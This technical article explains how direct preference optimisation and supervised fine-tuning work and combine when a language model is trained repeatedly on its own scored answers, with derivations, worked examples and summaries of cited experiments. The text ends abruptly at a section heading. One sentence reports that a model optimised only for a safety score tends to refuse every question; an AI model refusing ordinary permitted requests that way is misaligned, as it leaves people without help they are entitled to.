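# Direct preference optimisation and supervised fine-tuning in repeated self-training: how the two combine

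## Background: training a model on its own answers

A language model can generate its own training data. It writes several answers to a problem, the answers are marked with an answer key or by some other judge, and the model is trained on the results. Researchers call this self-training or self-improvement. They usually repeat the cycle several times, using the newly trained model to write the next batch of answers, and each cycle is called a round. The main appeal is lower cost, because people have to provide problems and a way to mark answers but don't have to write thousands of worked solutions.

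Two methods are commonly used to train a model on its own answers. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes the model more likely to produce the good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Both are part of post-training, which developers do after a model has learned to predict text from a huge corpus. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides current post-training into SFT, preference fine-tuning (which includes DPO) and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, the newest of the three.

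### The probability of a whole response

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a complete response $y$, made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, is the product of these step-by-step probabilities, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write it:

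$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ means all the tokens before position $t$, and $\pi$ is the policy, the reinforcement learning term for the model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) calculate the probability of the sentence "I want English food" using a toy model built from restaurant enquiries, which predicts each word from only the one before it. The model gives a probability of 0.25 for starting with "I", 0.33 for "want" after "I", 0.0011 for "English" after "want", 0.5 for "food" after "English" and 0.68 for ending the sentence there. The probability of the whole sentence is the product of these, about 0.000031.

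Five factors already give a small number, and real responses run to hundreds of tokens. If each of 300 tokens had probability 0.5, the product would be around $10^{-90}$, which a computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers would round to zero. Programs therefore work with logarithms. The log of a product is the sum of the logs, so the same response has a log-probability of about −208, which is easy to store and compare. Long responses get very negative totals whatever their quality, so a low log-probability alone doesn't mean an answer is bad. Training depends on how a response's log-probability changes and how it compares with another response's.

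### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT raises the probability of given target responses. Its loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is the negative log-probability of the target, averaged over the training examples:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

The subscript $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. Suppose the target has three tokens and the model currently assigns them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The loss is 0.11 + 0.22 + 0.69, or about 1.02, and most of it comes from the third token. If training raises that token's probability to 0.8, the loss drops to 0.55 and the probability of the whole response rises from 0.36 to 0.58.

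Supervised fine-tuning uses the same next-token objective as pretraining, as Jurafsky and Martin point out. It is called "supervised" only because each prompt comes with a desired response. Implementations differ slightly. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, computed the loss only on the response tokens. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, also divided the loss by the length of the response, so that long answers don't count for more than short ones.

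The supervised fine-tuning loss has a term only for the target response. Raising the target's probability lowers the total probability of all other responses, but the loss doesn't determine which of them become less likely.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, a chosen one and a rejected one. In an example Jurafsky and Martin give from a public dataset, the prompt asks what malaria is. The chosen response quotes a health agency's description of a serious disease spread by mosquitoes, and the rejected response is an admission of not knowing. The pair records only which response was preferred, so the chosen one may be excellent or just less bad than the other.

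To learn from such pairs, one needs an assumption about how quality produces preferences. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden score, or reward, $r$, and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends on the difference:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

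The letters $w$ and $l$ mark winner and loser, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the informative malaria answer has reward 2 and the unhelpful one reward 0, the model predicts that raters will prefer the first about 88% of the time. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so rewards of 12 and 10 would give the same prediction, and equal rewards would give 50%.

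In practice, we observe choices but not rewards, so we infer rewards that would make those choices likely. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, showed how to do this by fitting the policy directly, without a separate reward model.

The model suits human raters, who disagree with each other, better than it suits an answer key, under which the correct answer wins every comparison. The sigmoid reaches 1 only as the gap in rewards goes to infinity, so no finite gap fits such data best.

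### One round, step by step

Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, set out a round in a form that covers both training steps. With the marking made explicit, it goes like this:

1. Sample. The current model writes $N$ answers to each problem. Wu and colleagues used 50.
2. Judge. Something scores the answers. Wu and colleagues compared each final answer with a key, while other groups have used a reward model or the model being trained.
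3. Build the training set from the scored answers.
4. Train the model on that set. The updated model does the sampling in the next round.

The choice between SFT and DPO comes at step 3. A simple problem might ask how many eggs are whole if a shop receives 4 boxes of 12 eggs and finds 5 broken. The answer is 43. Here are eight invented samples from one model.

| Sample | Working | Final answer | Key |
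|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 12 = 48; 48 − 5 = 43 | 43 | correct |
| 2 | 4 × 12 = 48 | 48 | wrong |
| 3 | 12 + 12 + 12 + 12 = 48; 48 − 5 = 43 | 43 | correct |
| 4 | 12 − 5 = 7; 4 × 7 = 28 | 28 | wrong |
| 5 | 4 × 12 = 46; 46 − 5 = 41 | 41 | wrong |
| 6 | 4 × 12 = 48; 48 − 5 = 43 | 43 | correct |
| 7 | 12 − 5 = 7; 3 × 12 = 36; 36 + 7 = 43 | 43 | correct |
| 8 | 4 × 12 = 47; 47 − 5 = 43 | 43 | correct |

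An SFT round uses only samples 1, 3, 6, 7 and 8. That gives five training examples, each consisting of the problem and one accepted answer. Samples 1 and 6 are identical, so the most common solution gets double weight unless someone removes duplicates.

For a DPO round, every correct sample can be paired with every wrong one, giving up to 15 pairs. Pang and colleagues pair the samples in list order and restart the shorter list when it runs out. Five pairs built that way would be 1 over 2, 3 over 4, 6 over 5, 7 over 2 and 8 over 4. The model now trains on the wrong answers too. The pair 1 over 2, for instance, isolates a single mistake, forgetting the broken eggs.

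Sample 8 contains two arithmetic errors that cancel out, so the answer key accepts it. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) states the assumption behind this kind of filtering, that working is generally better when it leads to a right answer. This is probably true on average, but it is false for sample 8, and both kinds of training will reward its faulty working.

If all eight samples for a problem are wrong, the problem yields no training data for either SFT or DPO. Zelikman and colleagues dealt with this by giving the model the right answer as a hint and asking it to reason towards it, and Pang and colleagues by adding a human-written solution to the correct set. If all eight are right, SFT gains eight examples but DPO gains none, because there is no wrong answer to pair with a right one. A model that solves a problem 90% of the time will get all eight samples right about 43% of the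 time. So as the model improves over the rounds, the easier problems drop out of the DPO data but keep adding examples to the SFT data.

### On-policy data and KL divergence

Data are on-policy when the responses come from the current model, and off-policy when they come from another model, a person or an older version of the same model. DPO does not require on-policy data, and Rafailov and colleagues expected that practitioners would often reuse public preference datasets. Repeated DPO samples new responses each round, which keeps the data close to what the model currently writes, so the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) classes it as an on-policy method. The label is only approximately right, because the model changes during training and responses sampled at the start of a round are slightly off-policy by the end. Sampling new responses still seems to help, since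 *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) cites earlier experiments in which continuing DPO on a fixed dataset gave a worse policy than collecting and labelling new responses.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares a policy $\pi$ with a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the model from before training. It is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over responses sampled from the policy, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the reference splits its probability evenly between two answers and the policy moves to 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.37.

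DPO derives from an objective that rewards good responses and subtracts a penalty for distance from the reference model, scaled by a number called beta. The plain SFT loss has no such penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward learned from data is accurate only near the responses it came from, and a policy trained without the penalty may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. For example, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) note in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* that a model that maximises only a safety score tends to refuse every question.

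### Measuring accuracy with one attempt and with many

Most of the results on self-training are pass@1 figures, the share of problems that a model solves with one attempt. Pass@k is the share it solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate it. Draw $n$ samples for a problem, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

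$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

and then average over problems. The fraction is the chance that $k$ samples picked from the $n$ are all wrong. For the egg problem, with 5 correct out of 8, pass@1 is 0.63 and pass@2 is 0.89. The estimate assumes that the samples are independent draws from the model, a condition that *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) restates because later users have broken it.

Two models can have the same pass@1 but very different pass@k. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 50% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but with ten attempts the first still solves 50% and the second solves 99.9%. Pass@k therefore partly reflects output diversity, meaning how much a model's responses to the same prompt differ. Chen and colleagues found that the best sampling temperature (the setting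 that controls randomness) for one of their models was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, which they attributed to the greater variety of samples at the higher temperature. A training method that raises pass@1 by making the model repeat its most likely solution can leave pass@k unchanged or lower it.

### Where the methods came from

Self-training is older than language models, but its modern form with SFT goes back to STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022. Their loop generated reasoning, kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, fine-tuned on it and repeated. A 6-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 72.5% on a test of commonsense questions, compared with 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times larger. *EpiCaR* (2026) still uses STaR as its main iterative baseline.

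DPO appeared in 2023 as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it originally made one pass over a fixed set of preference pairs. In December 2023, *Some things are more CRINGE than others* by Xu, Lee and colleagues introduced "Iterative DPO", which repeats the training on new pairs. The trained model writes new responses, a reward model scores them, and the best and worst become a new pair. The second round raised the win rate on an instruction-following benchmark from 50.2% to 53.6%. Xiong and colleagues derived a similar procedure from theory in the same month, and in January 2024 Yuan and colleagues used the model itself to score its own responses.

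These early DPO loops worked on general instructions. Pang and colleagues observed in April 2024 that on reasoning problems the loops brought moderate gains at best and sometimes did harm. STaR-style loops had succeeded on such problems. Pang and colleagues' remedy was to add an SFT term to the DPO loss. A few months later, Wu and colleagues ran rounds of SFT, rounds of DPO and an alternation of the two on the same models and tasks. Few studies have made such direct comparisons over several rounds, and the early ones used models, such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, that are now several generations old.

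Either method can serve as the training step. The open questions are what each one does to the model and what happens when developers combine the two over repeated rounds.

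## How DPO learns from pairs, and how its update differs from SFT

DPO trains on two responses to a prompt where SFT trains on one, and its loss is derived from a reinforcement learning problem. The derivation explains parts of the loss that would otherwise seem arbitrary, such as the reference model and beta. Rafailov and colleagues first suppose that the reward of every response is known, find the best policy for that reward, and then work backwards from the policy to the reward.

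### From a reward to a loss

For a given reward $r(x,y)$, the objective with its KL penalty is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}$ means the average over responses sampled from the policy. KL divergence is an average over the same samples, so the two terms merge. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum:

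$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator summed to 1 over all responses. It doesn't, but we can divide it by its total, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, which shifts the whole expression by a constant and leaves the best policy where it was. A KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore

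$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the reference model splits its probability evenly between two answers with rewards 1 and 0. With $\beta = 0.5$, the better answer's probability is multiplied by about 7.4, and rescaling makes the split 88% to 12%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier is about 22,000, and the better answer gets more than 99.99%. A response that the reference model almost never writes will stay rare unless its reward is very high.

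We can't use this formula directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. A model with 50,000 tokens to choose from has about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues' way round this is to solve the formula for the reward instead. Taking logs and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

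The troublesome term now stands alone, and it depends on the prompt but not on the response. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. What remains is a formula for human preferences that contains two policies and no reward. The last step replaces $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and adjusts its parameters to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible. The result is easiest to write with the implicit reward, $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, which takes the place of the true reward. The loss for one pair is

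$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Computing it takes four log-probabilities, two from the model in training and two from the frozen reference.

The implicit reward is positive if a response is more likely under the policy than under the reference model, and negative if it is less likely. In the example with beta at 0.5, the best policy's implicit rewards are 0.28 and −0.72, while the true rewards were 1 and 0. Both are too low by $\beta \log Z$, about 0.72, so the difference between them is still 1. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this shift is harmless, because two reward functions that differ by an amount depending only on the prompt predict the same preferences and have the same best policy. Under mild assumptions, every reward function has an equivalent that can be written as an implicit reward.

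### What one DPO update does

Call the difference between the two implicit rewards the margin. Differentiating the loss gives the gradient, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\; \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\; \Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big]$$

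- The bracket sets the direction. One term raises the log-probability of the chosen response, the other lowers that of the rejected response, and both have the same coefficient.
- The sigmoid is a weight between 0 and 1. It equals the probability that the implicit rewards currently give to the wrong ordering of the pair, so it is large for pairs in the wrong order and small for pairs that the model already separates well.
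- Beta scales the whole update. It also sits inside the implicit rewards, where it controls how quickly the weight falls.

The reference model appears only in the weight, so it affects the size of each pair's gradient but not its direction.

Suppose beta is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 and lowered that of the rejected response by 3. The chosen response is then 7.4 times as likely as before, and the rejected one a twentieth as likely. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.5, the loss is 0.474 and the weight is 0.378. The table compares this case with some others.

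| Change in log-probability, chosen | Change in log-probability, rejected | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| −1 | −6 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.622 |
| +20 | −30 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Log-probability changes of −1 for the chosen response and −6 for the rejected one produce exactly the same loss and weight as changes of +2 and −3, because DPO computes both from the difference alone. In the first case, however, the chosen response has dropped to 37% of its original probability. A developer who watched only the loss could not tell the two cases apart, and in practice the probability of chosen responses often does fall.

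The derivation led to one best policy, and the data would determine it if the pairs compared every possible response to a prompt with every other. The differences would then fix all the probabilities up to a common factor, and the requirement that they sum to 1 would fix the factor. But a real dataset compares only two responses to a prompt, or perhaps a few dozen, so probability can move between those responses and all the others without changing the loss.

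Rafailov and colleagues tried a version of DPO without the weight and found that the language model could degenerate. A likely reason is that the log of a probability can fall without limit, so training can always improve the unweighted objective by making rejected responses less likely, even long after the model has learned which response is preferred.

Beta determines how far apart the two responses' changes in log-probability must be before the weight becomes small. The weight falls to 0.05 when the margin reaches 2.94, which requires a difference of about 6 with beta at 0.5, about 29 with beta at 0.1, and about 294 with beta at 0.01. A low beta therefore lets the policy move much further from the reference before a pair has little effect on the update. This is how DPO retains the KL penalty. Liu and colleagues describe the penalty as implicit in the use of the reference model, since the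 loss never computes the KL divergence.

How well this restraint works depends on the judge. If raters prefer one response 90% of the time, the average loss is lowest at a margin of 2.2, and any larger margin pushes the policy back towards the reference. With an answer key, no margin minimises the loss, and the weight keeps shrinking without reaching zero. In self-training with an answer key, beta, the length of training and the learning rate (the size of each update) therefore all limit how far the policy moves.

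### The SFT update beside it

For the same chosen response, the SFT gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

Unlike DPO, SFT has no term for a rejected response, no reference model, and no weight that shrinks once the model separates good answers from bad. At the start of DPO training, when the policy and the reference are identical, every pair has a weight of 0.5. The first DPO update is therefore $\beta/2$ times the difference between the SFT update on the chosen response and the SFT update on the rejected one.

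The SFT push also fades eventually, but only as the target itself approaches certainty, however likely any particular wrong answer is. Language models compute probabilities from raw scores called logits, by exponentiating the scores and rescaling them to sum to 1. When SFT trains on a token with probability $p$, the push on that token's logit is proportional to $1-p$.

Suppose a model chooses among three final answers to the egg problem, the correct 43 and the incorrect 48 and 28, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. SFT on 43 changes the three logits in the proportions +0.5, −0.3 and −0.2, so the logit of each incorrect answer falls in proportion to its current probability. DPO with 43 chosen and 48 rejected changes them in the proportions +1, −1 and 0. If we scale both steps so that the logit of 43 rises by 0.5, the resulting probabilities are as follows.

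| | 43 (correct) | 48 (wrong, rejected in the pair) | 28 (wrong, not in the pair) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After SFT | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| After DPO | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

DPO lowers the logit of the mistake in the pair more than SFT does, but lowers the logit of the mistake outside it less. The gap between the methods grows when the rejected answer is already rare. If 48 had a probability of only 0.001, SFT would barely change its logit, while DPO would still lower it as much as it raises 43's. In a real network, the logits share parameters and can't move independently, so actual results are messier.

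For longer responses, DPO and SFT also train on different tokens. In the background section's egg samples, sample 1 reads "4 × 12 = 48; 48 − 5 = 43" and sample 2 stops after "4 × 12 = 48". The multiplication has the same tokens and context in both samples, so its terms in the DPO bracket cancel exactly. DPO's update comes only from the tokens after it, where sample 1 subtracts the broken eggs and sample 2 ends. SFT on sample 1 also trains on the multiplication, although the model can already do it.

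Some pairs share almost no opening text. Sample 3 begins "12 + 12 + 12 + 12" and sample 4 begins "12 − 5 = 7", so little cancels. Because the pair doesn't show where the error is, DPO acts against every later step of sample 4, including correct ones such as "4 × 7 = 28". DPO is therefore most precise when the two responses share a long beginning, which is more likely when both come from the same model.

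### Is SFT a special case of the same thing?

DPO and SFT have different gradients, but they might still be solving related problems. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* that SFT, like DPO, learns an implicit reward, and that SFT is a special case of a more general form of imitation.

Part of this follows directly from the definition of the implicit reward, which lets us rewrite the SFT loss:

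$$-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\hat r(x,y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Lowering the SFT loss on a response is the same as raising its implicit reward. The reference-model term doesn't affect the gradient because the reference model is frozen.

Wang and colleagues go beyond this identity, starting from an objective in which the policy should match an expert's distribution of responses, with a KL penalty for moving away from the base model. They rewrite the problem as a search for a reward function. For any candidate reward, the inner task is to find the best policy under a KL penalty. DPO starts from this same inner problem, which has a known solution, so they can substitute that solution. They need two further assumptions to arrive at ordinary SFT.

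The first is about how to measure the mismatch between policy and expert. They choose total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Each such measure enters the rewritten problem through an associated function, its convex conjugate, which they take to be the identity function for total variation. The reward then enters the objective as a plain average over the expert's responses.

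The second assumption is, in effect, that all responses to a prompt have the same reward before training. Changing the model would then gain no reward, so the starting model counts as the best policy for the starting reward. Substituting the log-ratio for the reward then leaves the SFT objective, which is the average log-probability of the expert's responses, plus terms that Wang and colleagues treat as constants. They conclude that the KL penalty they began with has dropped out of the SFT gradient, so nothing limits how far the model moves from its starting point. To address this, they propose a lower learning rate during SFT.

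The conclusion that SFT lacks a KL restraint is right, but the equivalence with total variation holds only for small movements away from the reference. The conjugate of total variation is the identity only for values between −½ and ½, and the SFT loss doesn't keep the implicit reward inside that range. Using the identity everywhere replaces total variation with a much harsher measure of mismatch, equal to zero for a perfect match with the expert and infinite otherwise. If the policy must match the expert exactly, a KL penalty can't change it, which is why the penalty turns into a constant. SFT with unlimited data therefore converges on the expert's distribution whatever model it started from, while a real compromise between the expert and the base model would depend on both.

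Wang and colleagues also tested the idea with other measures of mismatch, for which the reference model doesn't drop out. One, based on the Pearson chi-squared divergence, adds a squared penalty on the log-ratio. Another, based on squared Hellinger distance, weakens the push on a response as its log-ratio grows. Both give SFT something like the shrinking weight in DPO. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, two models from before 2025, with each version of SFT and then ran DPO once. On AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following benchmark, Mistral's win rate after DPO was 16.7% with ordinary SFT, 19.0% with the Pearson version and 20.9% with the Hellinger version. For Llama, the figures were 16.2%, 17.7% and 17.3%.

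Before DPO, the models trained with modified SFT losses mostly scored slightly worse than the ordinary SFT models, so the stronger SFT model was not the better starting point for DPO. But on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, the Hellinger version of Llama scored 19.9% after DPO, below the 21.1% for ordinary SFT. The results fit the theory that restraining SFT helps later DPO, but a less heavily trained starting model might do better for other reasons.

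Any policy, however it was trained, has an implicit reward relative to any reference model, because the definition needs only the two models' probabilities. The equivalence therefore shows that SFT produces an implicit reward, but not that it produces the same one as DPO. SFT trains on demonstrations, which are evidence that certain responses deserve a higher reward. They give no evidence about the reward of a specific bad response, and the equivalence doesn't add any.

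In self-training with an answer key, the connection between the two methods is simpler and needs no assumption about total variation. The "expert" in an SFT round is the current model with its wrong answers filtered out. If a model solves a problem 62.5% of the time, a perfect SFT round would reduce the probability of wrong answers to zero and make every correct answer 1.6 times as likely. The result is the KL-penalised optimum for a reward that is equal for all correct answers and minus infinity for wrong ones. DPO on correct-over-wrong pairs also pushes the probability of wrong answers towards zero, but the pairs don't determine how to divide the probability among the correct ones. Both methods can therefore move towards a model that makes no mistakes, but through different updates. Actual rounds stop far short of that limit, and the difference between the updates matters throughout training.

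### Training with half of the DPO gradient

Removing the push against rejected responses tests whether that push is what DPO adds. A separate group, Wang, Wang and colleagues, ran this test in *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, and Why?* (December 2025). They split the gradient into a positive part, which raises the probability of the chosen response, and a negative part, which lowers the probability of the rejected one, and kept the DPO weight on both.

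Their main experiments used Pythia-2.8B, a small open model whose training history is fully documented. They trained it with SFT on a general chat dataset, then with a long DPO run on UltraFeedback, a fixed set of preference pairs. To see what each part of the gradient contributed, they collected the finished model's answers to questions from a different dataset. Every 1,000 steps, they checked whether a small update along the positive part, or along the negative part, would make those final answers more likely. This check doesn't measure whether the answers are good.

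Early in the run, the positive part moved the model towards its final answers and the negative part moved it away from them. Around step 3,500 the negative part became the main part moving the model towards those answers, and after about step 5,500 the positive part moved it away. The two parts stayed similar in size throughout, so the reversal didn't happen because one of them shrank. Wang and colleagues suspect overfitting, in which the chosen responses are useful targets at first but the model later learns their details too closely. The reversal disappeared when they used questions from the training set instead of new ones, which supports this explanation.

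When Wang and colleagues removed whichever part of DPO was working against the final answers, the win rate (the share of comparisons in which the model's answer was preferred) fell. In one run they left out the negative part for the first 3,000 steps, and in another they left out the positive part from step 6,000 onward. They report similar behaviour on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3-8B. They plot these win rates without giving numbers, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

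They do report win rates, averaged over three runs, for a variant called controlled DPO. It multiplies the chosen response's log-ratio by $1-\lambda$ and the rejected response's by $\lambda$, and gradually raises $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 during training. At the beginning, this is close to SFT on the chosen responses, except that it keeps a reference model and a shrinking weight. By the end, the update only pushes down the probability of rejected responses.

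| Model | Standard DPO | Controlled DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 76.7% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 72.1% | 87.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.1% | 78.3% |

The gains are large for two of the three models, but the comparison favours the new method because Wang and colleagues used held-out data to choose the timing of the shift for each model, while standard DPO ran with its usual settings. The changes in performance during training are more useful for comparing DPO with SFT. The positive-only phase brought limited improvement, and adding the negative part raised the win rate further. Performance usually fell once the negative part dominated.

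So the rejected responses add something that more training on the chosen ones does not, at least in this setting, but they are not enough on their own. Wang and colleagues argue that lowering the probability of a rejected response shifts that probability to other responses that were already likely. This helps if those responses are good, and the positive part keeps the model from collapsing when they aren't. When they skipped the initial SFT, the negative part had little influence compared with the positive part, which suggests that a model must be able to produce reasonable answers before it can benefit from moving away from bad ones.

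Wang and colleagues see the DPO weight mainly as protection against overfitting, because it reduces the influence of pairs that the model has already learned. A high weight means that the model has a pair in the wrong order, but it is not a reliable sign that the pair has a lot to teach. In their study, pairs with high weights did not consistently contribute more to the final answers.

All of these experiments trained once on a fixed dataset, without sampling new responses and repeating the cycle. A series of SFT rounds presumably also lacks what rejected responses contributed here. The timing is harder to apply to repeated training, because a DPO round often trains only briefly before new pairs replace the old ones. The model may therefore never reach the late stage in which the chosen responses become a hindrance.

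## Why DPO can make the preferred answer less likely

During DPO training, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses often both fall. The rejected response's probability falls faster, so the margin between them grows and the loss improves. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement, because the probability lost by the chosen responses must shift to other responses. SFT rarely makes its target responses less likely, since its loss improves only when they become more likely.

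*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) points out that training can keep lowering the loss by pushing the rejected response's probability towards zero, whatever happens to the chosen response. But this doesn't explain why the chosen response becomes less likely. Each update also pushes its probability up, so something must be outweighing that push.

### Where the lost probability goes

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, attribute the drop in the preferred answer's probability to the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities. When training pushes down an output that is already unlikely, the output that was most likely beforehand gains probability, and almost every other output loses it. They call this the squeezing effect.

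Suppose a model chooses among four final answers to the egg problem. It gives probability 0.70 to 48, the result of ignoring the broken eggs, 0.20 to the correct answer 43, 0.08 to 28 and 0.02 to 41. We push 41 down by taking an SFT step in reverse. With a step size of 1, the logit of 41 falls by 0.98, and each of the other logits rises by that answer's probability. Exponentiating these changes gives multipliers of 2.01 for 48, 1.22 for 43, 1.08 for 28 and 0.38 for 41. The multiplied probabilities add up to 1.75, so we divide each by 1.75. The table also shows the effect of pushing 48 down instead.

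| | 48 (wrong) | 43 (correct) | 28 (wrong) | 41 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| After pushing down 41 | 0.806 | 0.140 | 0.050 | 0.004 |
| After pushing down 48 | 0.596 | 0.281 | 0.100 | 0.023 |

The step raises the probability of 48, the most common mistake, by 0.106 and makes the correct answer less likely. Lowering the probability of 41 frees only 0.016, so most of the gain comes from 43 and 28, which the step didn't target. An answer becomes more likely only if its multiplier is above the average of 1.75, and 48 pulls that average up because it holds most of the probability.

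The effect is weaker when the starting distribution is flatter. If the four probabilities were 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, the same step on the last answer would raise the first two, and the third would fall only from 0.20 to 0.19.

The example contains only the negative half of a DPO update. If the pair were 43 over 41 and both pushes acted on the same choice of token, their effects on the logits of 48 and 28 would cancel, and 43 would rise to 0.41. In longer responses the cancellation is only partial, because once the two responses diverge, the model predicts their tokens after different text, and the push on the chosen tokens no longer directly offsets the push on the rejected ones. Because all contexts share the same parameters, the squeeze can also spread to similar contexts, including those in the chosen response. Ren and Sutherland proved the squeezing effect for a simple classifier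 but left the interaction of the two pushes in a full language model to later work, so that part of the argument rests on experiments.

### What happened in language models

Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two small Qwen1.5 models. They used 5,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback and 5,000 from Anthropic-HH, a collection of conversations that people rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. During training, they tracked the log-probabilities of many kinds of response to 500 of the prompts, including the chosen and rejected responses, paraphrases of both, answers to unrelated questions and scrambled words.

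During SFT, the average log-probability of chosen responses rose from about −130 to −90. During DPO, the log-probability of every kind of response Ren and Sutherland tracked eventually fell. Paraphrases of rejected responses fell faster than paraphrases of chosen ones, so the model was still learning the preference. To find where the probability had gone, Ren and Sutherland recorded the log-probability of the most likely next token at every position in each chosen response. The total rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs (passes over the data). The squeezing effect predicts this rise, which was faster than the one SFT had produced for the chosen responses.

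They also found that the probabilities of the tracked responses fell faster during DPO after ten epochs of SFT than after one. They attribute this to longer SFT making the model's distribution more peaked and eventually making the rejected responses rarer, so that DPO pushes down outputs that are already very unlikely. This suggests a risk in running a long SFT stage before DPO. However, the experiment used a fixed dataset and a single DPO run. In self-training, developers can sample new responses after an SFT round, so the rejected ones would be outputs that the updated model does produce.

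Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, tested the mechanism by changing the loss. Their method weakens the push down on a rejected response only when its probability is already low. They compared it with ordinary DPO on four models and two datasets, and in all eight combinations their method made the chosen responses more likely than before training. For Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH, the average change in the log-probability of chosen responses went from −11.9 with ordinary DPO to about +1.2. The result supports the squeezing account, but the experiment can't separate that effect from a second one. The method also slows the growth of the margin, which keeps the DPO weight higher for longer and so strengthens the push up on the chosen response.

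### SFT on both responses before DPO

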